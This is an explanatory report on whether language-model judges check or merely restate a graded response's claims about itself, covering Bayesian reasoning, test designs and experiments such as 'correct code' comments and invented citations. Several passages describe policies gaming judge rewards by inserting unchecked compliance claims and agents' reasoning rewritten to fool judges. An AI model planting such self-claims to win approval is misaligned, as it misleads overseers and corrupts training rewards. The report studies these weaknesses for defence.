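# Whether chain-of-thought judges check or repeat a response's claims about itself

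## Language-model judges and the claims that answers make about themselves

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's writing, either by scoring a single response to a question or by picking the better of two. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which compare a response with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided much of the early case for the practice. On its set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the first-turn votes in which neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

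Responses often contain self-claims, which are statements about the response's own correctness, checking, quality, compliance or author. Examples include claims that a specialist wrote the response, that someone checked the result, or that the response meets every requirement. Self-claims are easy to write and can be false. Many judges now write out their reasons, called a rationale, before they give a verdict. The rationale could test a self-claim or repeat it as a reason for a high score. This report is about whether judges that write rationales test self-claims, and whether they do so better than judges that only output a number.

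### What a judge reads and what it returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic judging setup as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives (the question, grading instructions, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge's only evidence is x, C and what the model already knows. A response's claims about itself are part of x, so the response supplies part of the evidence for its own grade.

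In pointwise grading, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 0 to 9. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

Pairwise verdicts can depend on which response comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order, it kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run every comparison twice and count a win only if both runs agreed. Pointwise scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences between responses. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that context easily influences a score when the judge has no reference answer, and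 a response's claim about itself is one such piece of context.

Pointwise scoring also takes fewer calls to the judge than comparing every pair, eight instead of 28 for a set of eight responses. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with pointwise scores for this reason, since training involves constant calls to the judge.

### Where judges are used

The first major use of judges was in benchmarks, where a judge scores many models' answers to the same questions and the average scores determine the ranking. Developers also use judges to filter synthetic training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. There, the model being trained (the policy) produces responses, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

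Reward from a judge is often based on a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard calculation. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of all positive weights. Any behaviour that the rubric penalises lowers the reward, which is kept between 0 and 1. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets only the first and third, its reward should be 0.7. If the response also claims to meet the second, and the judge accepts this claim without checking it, the reward becomes 1.0.

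The question matters more for agents, meaning models that act over many steps in a browser or other software. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a common set-up for web agents in which the judge receives what the agent observed (a screenshot, say), the reasoning it wrote and the action it took at every step, then labels the run a success or failure. The judge's input therefore includes the agent's commentary as well as the record of events.

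### Judges that score directly, judges that reason, and judges trained to reason

A direct-scoring judge outputs its score or choice without first giving reasons. Classical reward models work this way, as do ordinary language models fine-tuned on examples that pair a response with only a score.

A chain-of-thought judge writes a rationale before its verdict, and the simplest way to get a rationale is to ask for one in the prompt. In their standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to begin with a short explanation. In their prompt for mathematics, they told it to solve the problem independently, step by step, before comparing the answers with its own.

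A reasoning-trained judge is a chain-of-thought judge trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of responses, each with a known better response. For mathematics, the worse response was one that did not match the known answer. For everyday requests, it was a response to a distorted version of the request. The judge writes its reasoning and picks the better response, then receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several attempts at the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

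Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to reproduce the reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judges by the formula 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the larger model's, so a miss of three points still received a reward of about 0.89. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from a drop in malformed judgments, from between 5 and 10% to under 1%.

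In both recipes, the reinforcement reward depends only on the verdict, so a rationale that repeats a self-claim receives the same reward as one that recomputes the answer if both reach the correct verdict. This training discourages repetition only to the extent that its examples include cases where repetition leads to the wrong verdict, and neither team set out to supply false self-claims for that purpose.

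It is reasonable to hope that writing a rationale will help a judge find errors in an answer, much as a teacher who redoes a sum notices that the pupil's total is off. Whitehouse and colleagues report that, in their rationales, their trained judges outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether the responses are correct.

There was also early evidence in favour. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to each of ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted how often it judged a wrong answer correct. This happened in 14 of 20 gradings with the standard prompt and in 6 of 20 with a prompt that told the model to solve the problem itself first. Twenty gradings by a 2023 model is a small sample. The standard prompt also asked for an explanation, so both versions were chain-of-thought judges. Solving the problem first helped, but the comparison doesn't show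 whether writing in general beats scoring directly.

### Five kinds of self-claim

Self-claims differ in what it would take to test them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What a judge can test from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "A structural engineer with twenty years of practice prepared this answer." | Nothing about the author. The content may still be open to checking. |
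| Plain assertion of correctness | "This is the correct answer." | The whole claim, if the question contains everything needed to work it out. |
| Claimed verification | "I ran the test suite and every test passed." | Usually not whether the check took place. Sometimes whether its result could be true. |
| Narrated progress | "The form went through, so the booking is complete." | Very little, unless the judge also has a record of what happened. |
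| Claimed compliance with the grading criteria | "This summary covers all four required points in under 100 words." | Anything visible or countable in the response. Not criteria that turn on outside facts. |

Authority is the hardest of the five to test. An answer can also claim it indirectly, through citations. To study what they call authority bias, Ye and colleagues attached invented book citations to answers. A judge that can't look up the book has to rely on memory, and would have trouble telling an obscure real book from an invented one.

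A response that says it verified something makes two claims, that someone performed a check and that the thing checked is right. For a sum, the judge can settle the second claim by doing the sum itself, and then the first no longer matters. The judge often can't do this for software, because whether a test suite passed depends on files and a running program. You et al. list execution results, database records and live web pages among the things a judge cannot recover from the text it was given. They make the same point about specialist facts, such as whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information.

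How well a judge can check an agent's account of its own progress depends a lot on what the evaluation's designers give the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that use software tools, gives its judge the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database, so the judge can check the agent's account against them. A judge may still fail to use such evidence. *Gaming the Judge* rewrote only the agent's reasoning and left every observation and action unchanged, and this alone produced many false acceptances, even though the input contained the contradicting evidence.

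The kinds also overlap in practice. For example, "I have reviewed this against all the criteria and it meets them" is both claimed verification and claimed compliance.

### One wrong answer, three rationales

Take a simple problem. A jacket costs $80. A shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the jacket cost now? The right answer is $54. Suppose a response reads:

> The discounts come to 25% + 10% = 35%. 35% of $80 is $28, and $80 − $28 = $52. The jacket costs $52. I have double-checked this calculation and it is correct.

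The closing sentence is a claimed verification. A pointwise judge scoring from 1 to 10 might write any of these three rationales. The first is a restatement because it gives the self-claim as a reason for the verdict without testing it.

> The response sets out its steps clearly and arrives at $52. The calculation has been double-checked, which confirms the result. Score: 9.

Another judge solves the problem afresh.

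> After the first discount the price is 80 × 0.75 = $60. After the second it is 60 × 0.90 = $54. The response gives $52, which is wrong. Score: 2.

A third traces the answer's own steps.

> The response adds the two discounts, but the 10% applies to the reduced price, so they cannot be added. The later arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong figure. Score: 2.

The two low-scoring rationales don't mention the double-check. They don't need to, because each contains an independent check, meaning work whose result could contradict the self-claim.

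A judge could write the restatement and miss any error in the response, because none of it depends on the numbers 80, 25 or 10. With the final figure changed, it would fit a response of $54 or $5.20 equally well. (The next section formalizes this difference between checking and repeating.) But the restatement looks like reasoning, so a reader who skims rationales for signs of diligence could easily accept it.

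Having a judge solve the problem itself fails when the judge copies its solution from an answer it is grading. In a bookshop-bill example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 graded two answers under the standard prompt. It wrote out the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295, the figure in one of the answers. When asked the question separately, it got $280. In another case, the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently first, but it reproduced one answer's working line by line, including a miscount. Neither copied answer made a claim about itself, so seeing a worked answer was enough to mislead the judge.

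Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often a judge accepts wrong answers, using small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, which remained in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge working independently would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake itself, and Zhou estimates from the judge's own error rate that this would happen at most about 7% of the time. The 71.9% rate therefore means that the "recomputed" answers depended heavily on the answers they were supposed to test. A rationale can show every line of working and still be closer to a restatement of the answer under review than to a fresh solution.

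Having the judge solve the problem itself has other limits. A judge that cannot solve the problem gains little by trying, and may mark down a correct answer. A judge that compares only final figures will also pass a response that reached $54 through bad reasoning and luck. Many responses, such as essays and plans, have no final figure to compare.

Tracing the steps works better on bad reasoning, but how well it works depends on what the judge compares each step with. In the jacket answer, all three calculations are right: 25 + 10 is 35, 35% of 80 is 28, and 80 − 28 is 52. A judge that checks only the arithmetic would find no fault and might well report that the double-check holds up. To find the error, the judge has to go back to the question and check whether adding the discounts was allowed. Tracing is also weak at catching omissions, because a missing step leaves no line to inspect, and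 it can't be used when a response gives only its result.

A fluent argument can also mislead the judge. In a logic puzzle from Zheng and colleagues, oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, so bananas cost more than both. Two responses called this conclusion false, and one explained at some length that the statements contradicted each other. GPT-4 judged both responses accurate and preferred the one that explained the supposed contradiction, citing its clarity. When given the puzzle without the responses, GPT-4 answered correctly.

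## When a claim of correctness is evidence, and how checking differs from repeating

A judge that ignored every claim a response makes about itself would lose some information. If a model usually writes "I checked this" only after checking, that sentence is some evidence, perhaps weak, that the answer is right. How much weight a judge should give it depends on how much more often it appears in correct answers than in wrong ones.

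### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write the judge's belief as odds, meaning the probability that the answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Then:

odds after seeing the claim = odds before × P(claim | correct) / P(claim | wrong)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A claim counts in the answer's favour if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

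In an invented example, 60 of every 100 answers are correct. Half of the correct answers (30) and 40% of the wrong ones (16) contain the sentence "I have double-checked this". Of the 46 answers with that sentence, 30 are correct, so a judge that finds it should raise its estimated probability that the answer is correct from 60% to about 65%. The table, whose figures are also invented, compares this with other evidence the judge might get.

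| What the judge learns | Frequency among correct answers | Frequency among wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response makes the claim | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 65% |
| The response doesn't make the claim | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 56% |
| The response makes a claim that every response makes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |
| The judge's own check passes | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 88% |
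| The judge's own check fails | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 9% |

Even an imperfect check is much stronger evidence than the claim. Assuming the check's errors are unrelated to the claim, adding the claim raises the probability that the response is correct from 88% to 90% if the check passes, and from 9% to 10% if it fails.

Restating the claim in a rationale adds no evidence. The judge can restate it just as easily whether the answer is right or wrong, so the restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the judge may then treat its own restatement as further support. Counting the same claim twice would raise its belief that the answer is right to 70%, and counting it three times would raise it to 75%.

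A real check gives a model new evidence, even though it uses only the question and the response, because the model doesn't have the result until it does the sum. Unlike a restatement, that result can contradict the answer. An ideal reasoner would gain no evidence from the check, since it would see at once that the jacket costs $54.

By the same logic, a check is weaker evidence if the judge copies its working from the answer. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of incorrect answers. If it also accepted 95% of correct ones (an invented figure), its approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, roughly the same as that of the double-check sentence.

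### Why the value of a claim can disappear

The 50% and 40% in the example describe a particular population of answers. They might hold for a model that never had a reason to impress a judge, and it would then be rational to trust its claims a little. Judges seem to read claims as though they came from such a model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added notes to the input of judges that grade agents, and found that a note moved verdicts more when it was worded decisively ("definitely" rather than "might") and when its supposed source was more credible. Giving more weight to confident wording is sensible as long as confident claims are more often right.

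But wording is easy to change, so when a judge's score is the reward in training, a claim that raises the score becomes more common in both correct and wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The ratio could even fall below 1 if the judge already accepts most correct answers, because wrong answers then have more to gain from the claim. A judge that still gives the claim its old weight is then giving it too much. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the final responses for claims of compliance and similar self-description. Regrading those responses with no credit for claims alone cut the run's average score from 0.830 to 0.404.

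### Two routes from a claim to a score

A judge may give the same response different scores on different runs. *TrustJudge* (2025) therefore treats the score as a probability distribution, and notes that reporting only the likeliest score loses information. For a task x, a response y, a rationale r and a score s, the distribution is:

p(s | x, y) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · p(s | x, y, r)

The probability that a judge gives score s is the probability of writing each possible rationale times the probability of giving s after it, summed over all rationales. Nobody can list every possible rationale, but sampling gives an estimate. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to write a rationale checking a solution and then answer Yes or No to whether the solution was correct. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score and averaged it over 32 sampled rationales.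 Their direct-scoring version produced the probability of "Yes" without writing a rationale.

We can split the response into an answer a and a self-claim c, so that y = (a, c). The claim appears in both factors of the sum. It can change which rationales the judge is likely to write, for example by leading the judge to restate the claim or skip a check it would otherwise have made. It can also directly raise the score that follows a given rationale, even one that identifies an error. A direct-scoring judge is subject only to the direct effect, but this doesn't make it safer, because it writes no rationale. A rationale that includes a real check can outweigh the claim, provided the score follows the rationale.

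Another invented example separates the two routes. A judge grades a wrong answer, and without the claim 70% of its rationales find the error. It accepts the answer after 10% of the rationales that find the error and 90% of those that miss it, for an overall acceptance rate of 34%. With the claim, only 50% of its rationales find the error, and the two acceptance rates rise to 20% and 95%, for an overall rate of 57.5%. Changing only the acceptance rates would give 42.5% overall, so the direct effect is 8.5 points. Changing only the mix of rationales would give 50%, so the effect through the rationale is 16 points. The two effects sum to 24.5 points rather than the full 23.5 because they interact.

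This calculation is a form of causal mediation analysis, which *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied to models' reasoning chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used it to measure the effect of planted hints on multiple-choice answers. Adapted to a judge, with r a rationale written without the claim and r′ one written with it, the formulas are:

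direct effect = average of p(s | x, (a, c), r) − p(s | x, a, r)

effect through the rationale = average of p(s | x, a, r′) − p(s | x, a, r)

### Four tests

One test is to grade the same response with and without its claim about itself. If the score changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the response's wording affected the score, but the test doesn't show how. Deleting the claim also shortens the response, so a good control replaces the claim with a neutral sentence of the same length. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, which suggests that a note's influence came from its assertion.

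Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and removed the content the rubric criterion required but left the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When Fan and Yoon instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content made some difference, but both models still gave credit in most cases without it. Generic statements include safety advice and hedging as well as assurances, so these figures don't isolate the effect of self-claims.

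One way to test whether a claim influences a judge is to change the claim and keep the answer the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked judges to compare a language model's summary with one from an older extractive program. They showed the summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an uninformative but credible badge, or swapped labels followed by the true ones. They call a judge cue-invariant if neither its ranking nor measurable features of its explanation change with the labels. An equivalent test for self-claims would have a judge grade the same answer with "this is correct", with "this may contain an error" and with a neutral sentence.

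This test shows whether the judge responds to what the claim asserts, but not whether responding is a mistake. If the judge can tell from the question whether the response is correct, as with the jacket, the claim shouldn't change its verdict. If the claim is that a test suite passed and the judge can't run the tests, a small change may be rational, depending on the likelihood ratio.

One test has the judge solve the task before it sees the answer. The judge's solution then depends on x alone, so neither the claim nor the answer's working can affect it. If the judge gets $54 on its own but accepts $52 when it sees the response, it was able to find the error but didn't. If it also gets $52 on its own, its acceptance is only weak evidence that it deferred to anything. Because the test hides both the claim and the working, the experimenter can separate their effects only by also running the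 deletion test. The claim can also still affect the judge's final comparison of its solution with the answer.

One of the four tests is to **edit the rationale**. The experimenter keeps the task and response fixed, removes the sentence that restates the claim (or substitutes a rationale written without the claim), and lets the judge finish. If the score falls, the restatement was contributing to it. If it doesn't, the restatement may have had no effect, though the claim may still have influenced the score directly. Only this test separates the claim's direct effect from its effect through the restatement, but it requires control over the judge's text, which providers that hide their models' reasoning may not offer. The edited rationale may also be unlike anything the judge would write, in which case the result is weak evidence about ordinary grading.

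Reading rationales alone is a poor way to tell whether a claim influenced a judge. Zaman and Srivastava found that rationales could carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, so a rationale that doesn't mention a claim may still have been influenced by it. A mention doesn't prove influence either. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges sometimes mentioned an answer's citations but still declared a tie, and the paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it.

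### Measures

For verdicts of "correct" or "wrong", the main measures are as follows. Numerical scores first need a cut-off for what counts as acceptance.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on correct answers | The share of correct answers that the judge accepts with the claim, minus the share it accepts without it |
| Change in accuracy on wrong answers | The share of wrong answers that the judge rejects with the claim, minus the share it rejects without it |
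| Change in false acceptance rate | The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts with the claim, minus the share it accepts without it |
| Flip rate | The share of all verdicts that differ with and without the claim |
| Failure-to-success flip rate | Of the wrong answers that the judge rejects without the claim, the share it accepts with it |
| Robustness rate | 1 − flip rate |
| Consistency rate | The share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge grades an unchanged input twice |
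| Excess | Consistency rate − robustness rate |

In pairwise comparison, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better response. Picking the worse response is the closest equivalent to a false acceptance.

An increase in false acceptance can look very different in absolute and relative terms. In *Gaming the Judge*, rewriting an agent's reasoning to blame the website for its problems raised false acceptance by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for o4-mini. The relative increases differed much more, at 50% and 117%, because o4-mini started from a much lower rate.

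Papers define "flip rate" differently. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses the term much as the table does, comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the unaltered text, and stresses that the rate measures stability rather than correctness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it means disagreement among repeated runs on the same input. *Gaming the Judge* counts only flips from failure to success. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) report a "verdict shift rate", the share of verdicts that change when two responses swap labels. Swapping labels changes more than adding one claim does, because one response loses the favourable label and the other gains it. Both papers also report the share of rationales that mention the label.

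The robustness rate comes from Ye and colleagues, and *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside accuracy. On its own, it mixes the effect of the claim with ordinary randomness. When Ye and colleagues added invented citations, GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.846 and Claude 3.5 had 0.865, so Claude 3.5 looks slightly steadier. But their consistency rates on that dataset were 0.856 and 0.915. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) corrects for randomness by using the excess, which here is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate. The excess is about 0.01 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.05 for Claude 3.5, so GPT-4-Turbo looks steadier after the correction.

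None of these stability measures shows whether a change did harm. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which are direct-scoring judges that return a probability for each option. An invented citation on the worse response raised the typical model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.81, and one on the better response lowered it to 0.41. The models avoided the response with the citation, whether it was better or worse. If the experiment had placed citations only on worse responses, this would have looked like an improvement. Looking only at verdicts can also miss smaller effects. With citations and several other cues, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict, which matters if the probability serves as a training reward.

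### Why wrong answers need their own figures

Averaging a judge's accuracy over correct and wrong answers can hide the effect of a response's claim to be correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to programs, half of them correct and half wrong. On C++, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct programs rose from 65.2% to 81.8%, but its accuracy on wrong programs fell from 79.3% to 63.5% because it accepted more of them. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.7%.

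The measured effect also depends on the share of programs that are correct. If 90% had been correct, the same judge's overall accuracy would have risen from about 67% to 80%, making the comment look very helpful.

Adding the comment lowered the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted correct programs 3.1 times as often as wrong ones, and with it only 2.2 times as often. If 60% of programs were correct, an accepted program would be correct about 83% of the time without the comment and 77% with it. Rejections became more reliable because the judge rejected fewer correct programs. But training rewards a policy for acceptances, and the comment increased the share of those that went to wrong code.

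## Experiments that add authority and correctness claims to answers

The C++ results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a larger experiment on judges that reason in writing. Moon and colleagues collected C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each language, they picked 200 problems, with one correct and one wrong program per problem, for a total of 2,000 programs. Every wrong program ran but gave wrong output, so a judge could find the fault only by working out what the code did.

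Each judge had instructions to read the task, reason through the code's logic, possibly by simulating parts of it, and then write an explanation followed by a verdict. The judges had no reference solution or test results. They graded each program without comments and again with a one-line comment at the top. One kind of comment was a claim that the code was correct, and another was a claim that an expert wrote it. The table shows the percentage of programs each judge accepted, averaged over the five languages.

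| Judge | Programs | No comment | Comment calls the code correct | Comment credits an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 86.5 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 40.5 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct | 66.0 | 82.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong | 20.6 | 37.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Correct | 52.6 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Wrong | 20.8 | 43.3 | 19.8 |

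The plain assertion raised false acceptance by 11 points for GPT-4o, 17 for Claude and 22 for Llama. The expert comment changed it by about 2 points or less. Larger size did not make GPT-4o more resistant, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini's false acceptance rose by only 8 points.

All ten wordings of the expert comment combined a credential with a promise that the code was correct, yet they had less effect than the bare two-word comment. The results therefore don't show that judges accept assertions and ignore credentials. Moon and colleagues don't explain the difference. Judges may treat the two-word comment as a label added by someone who had checked the program, and the expert's guarantee as advertising, though this is a guess. The expert comments also serve as a rough control, because their small effect suggests that the mere presence of a comment didn't change the verdicts.

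Comments attributing the code to a beginner lowered acceptance of correct programs by 5 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Claude, though these comments also warned of possible mistakes.

### Did the judges stop checking, or lower the bar?

A judge could accept more wrong programs because it examines them less carefully, or because it examines them as before and then asks for less evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, offers a way to separate these. Suppose that each program leaves the judge with some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge accepts whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. If the evidence follows one bell curve for correct programs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones, then the distance between the curves is:

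d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of wrong programs accepted)

Here z turns a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A judge that can't tell correct from wrong programs has a d′ of 0. The cut-off, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a lower c means a more lenient judge.

Moon and colleagues report the acceptance rates needed for this calculation but didn't do it themselves. The table gives their C++ results. The value before the arrow is for programs without a comment calling them correct, and the value after it is for programs with one.

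| Judge | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% → 94.8% | 41.6% → 51.0% | 1.47 → 1.60 | −0.52 → −0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% → 81.8% | 20.7% → 36.5% | 1.21 → 1.25 | 0.21 → −0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.0% → 81.4% | 22.5% → 46.0% | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.31 → −0.40 |

The judges became more lenient, but their ability to tell correct code from wrong code didn't fall. The small rises in d′ aren't evidence that the comment helped, because with 200 programs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.15. Across these three judges and all five languages, d′ rose in 12 of the 15 cases and fell in three, by at most 0.11.

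We can see much the same thing without assuming bell curves. The comment removed about half of GPT-4o's rejections of correct C++ programs (from 10.5% to 5.2%), but only about a sixth of its rejections of wrong ones (from 58.4% to 49.0%). If GPT-4o had accepted the comment's claim on a fixed share of programs, both rejection rates would have fallen by the same proportion. Claude's rejections of correct and wrong programs fell by 48% and 20%, a similar gap. So whatever examination the judges did still affected their verdicts, and the comment mostly changed verdicts where they were already somewhat uncertain.

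This is less harmful than a judge that stops checking, but how much less depends on whether every response includes the claim. If they all do, the evaluator can require a higher score and roughly undo the effect. If only some do, those responses gain an advantage over the rest. In the signal-detection model, adding the comment had the same effect as moving a program about a fifth of the way from a typical wrong program to a typical correct one for GPT-4o, two fifths for Claude and four fifths for Llama. On JavaScript, Llama accepted 48.0% of wrong programs with a comment claiming they were correct and 48.5% of correct programs without one.

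A judge's starting leniency also varies with the prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on three other sets of programs, with a prompt that asked for a verdict and an explanation. GPT-4o accepted at most 5% of wrong programs but rejected between 45% and 74% of correct ones. It was far stricter than in Moon and colleagues' experiment, although some of the difference may come from the programs.

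### Finding the bug and passing the program anyway

One of Moon and colleagues' published examples shows how a judge's rationale can reflect a lower standard. The task is to calculate how many power strips are needed to turn one socket into at least a given number. The incorrect program sometimes prints 0 when the answer is 1. Without a comment, the judge identified this fault and rejected the program. When a comment called the code correct, the judge still noted in passing that the output should logically be 1, but it concluded that the program implemented the logic correctly and accepted it.

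This rationale makes an independent check instead of restating the claim. The check contradicts the claim, but the verdict doesn't reflect the check, so the claim seems to have influenced the verdict directly. The rationale for the version with an expert comment failed differently. It concludes that the output should be 1 but never compares this with the 0 that the program prints. These two rationales were hand-picked, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

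Moon and colleagues also tried to make the judge check more concretely. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write at least three test cases from the task description, each with an input and an expected output. The same model then received the tests and the program and, without running any code, reasoned about what the program would do on each input.

On Python, the comment calling the code correct lowered Gemini's accuracy on wrong programs by 11.7 points under the ordinary prompt and by 6.7 points under the one with test cases. It raised accuracy on correct programs by almost the same amount under both prompts, 8.4 and 8.1 points.

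The test-case prompt reduced the loss, but it also made the judge less accurate on programs without any comment. Acceptance of correct programs fell from 79.7% to 63.8%, d′ from 1.18 to 0.87, and average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.8%. This may be because the judge has to predict both what a program should print and what it will print, and a mistake in either prediction can make a correct program look broken. Executing the test would give a result that doesn't depend on the judge's simulation of the program.

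### Citations, endorsements and ranks

Experiments on authority began with citations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fabricated citations could disrupt judges' accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that invented citations affected some judges much more than they affected GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5. After correction for ordinary randomness, the effect was 0.24 for ChatGPT and 0.14 for GPT-4o. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books or quotations. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for bias in the material, each identified the authority cue in 84% of cases. A judge may therefore spot a suspicious citation when asked, yet fail to discount it while grading.

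Endorsements had only a small effect on scores for mathematics. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave judges solutions that all contained errors, and added a sentence claiming that an expert had validated the work, which is both a claimed verification and an appeal to authority. Across four judges and six sets of problems, the sentence raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases. The average rise across those 18 cases alone was 2.49%.

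Qwen 2.5 72B's scores before the endorsement are more worrying, because it gave these wrong solutions an average of between 2.6 and 3.6 out of 5, depending on the problem set. A rise of 2.5% on a score of 3.5 is less than a tenth of a point, so the model gave most of the undeserved credit even without the endorsement. The experiment included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the model was scoring all solutions leniently or had become worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

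Author labels can matter more when there is no single right answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, judges chose between two explanations of everyday questions. They most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and least favoured those labelled as being of unknown origin. The judges had to give their choice before a short reason, so they weren't chain-of-thought judges, and the reason could not have informed the choice.

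Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether an endorser's rank affects a model's answers. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line in which someone endorsed one of the options. The endorser held one of four ranks, which in medicine ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a student's endorsement of a wrong option lowered accuracy on one set of medical questions by 2 points, and a physician's lowered it by 36. The model also became more confident in its answers. A physician's endorsement of the correct option raised accuracy by 38 points.

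There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the models were answering questions rather than grading answers. Second, Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave the options, before it wrote any reasoning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. Third, the models were weak without hints. On algebra they got between 18% and 36% right, not much better than guessing. Deferring to a professor is sensible when a model can't do the problem, but harmful when it could have found the answer itself.

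Not every kind of rank affects a model's answers. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on a benchmark of 220,564 prompts that crossed true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Adding either kind of citation raised the rate of hallucination (made-up content), but the prestige of the cited publication made a negligible difference.

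### When the answer shows its reasoning

Many answers now come with the reasoning that produced them, and this reasoning contains many small claims about the response itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which a model tries to name the woman in a music video. The model recalls the wrong album, settles on the wrong person, writes that it should make sure, and then confirms its answer without consulting anything.

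Tu and colleagues had judges mark answers right or wrong, first from the answer alone and then with the answering model's reasoning visible. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own. Qwen3-8B, the answering model, got 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, which are converted in the table to acceptance rates for wrong and correct answers.

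| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Correct accepted, answer only | Correct accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
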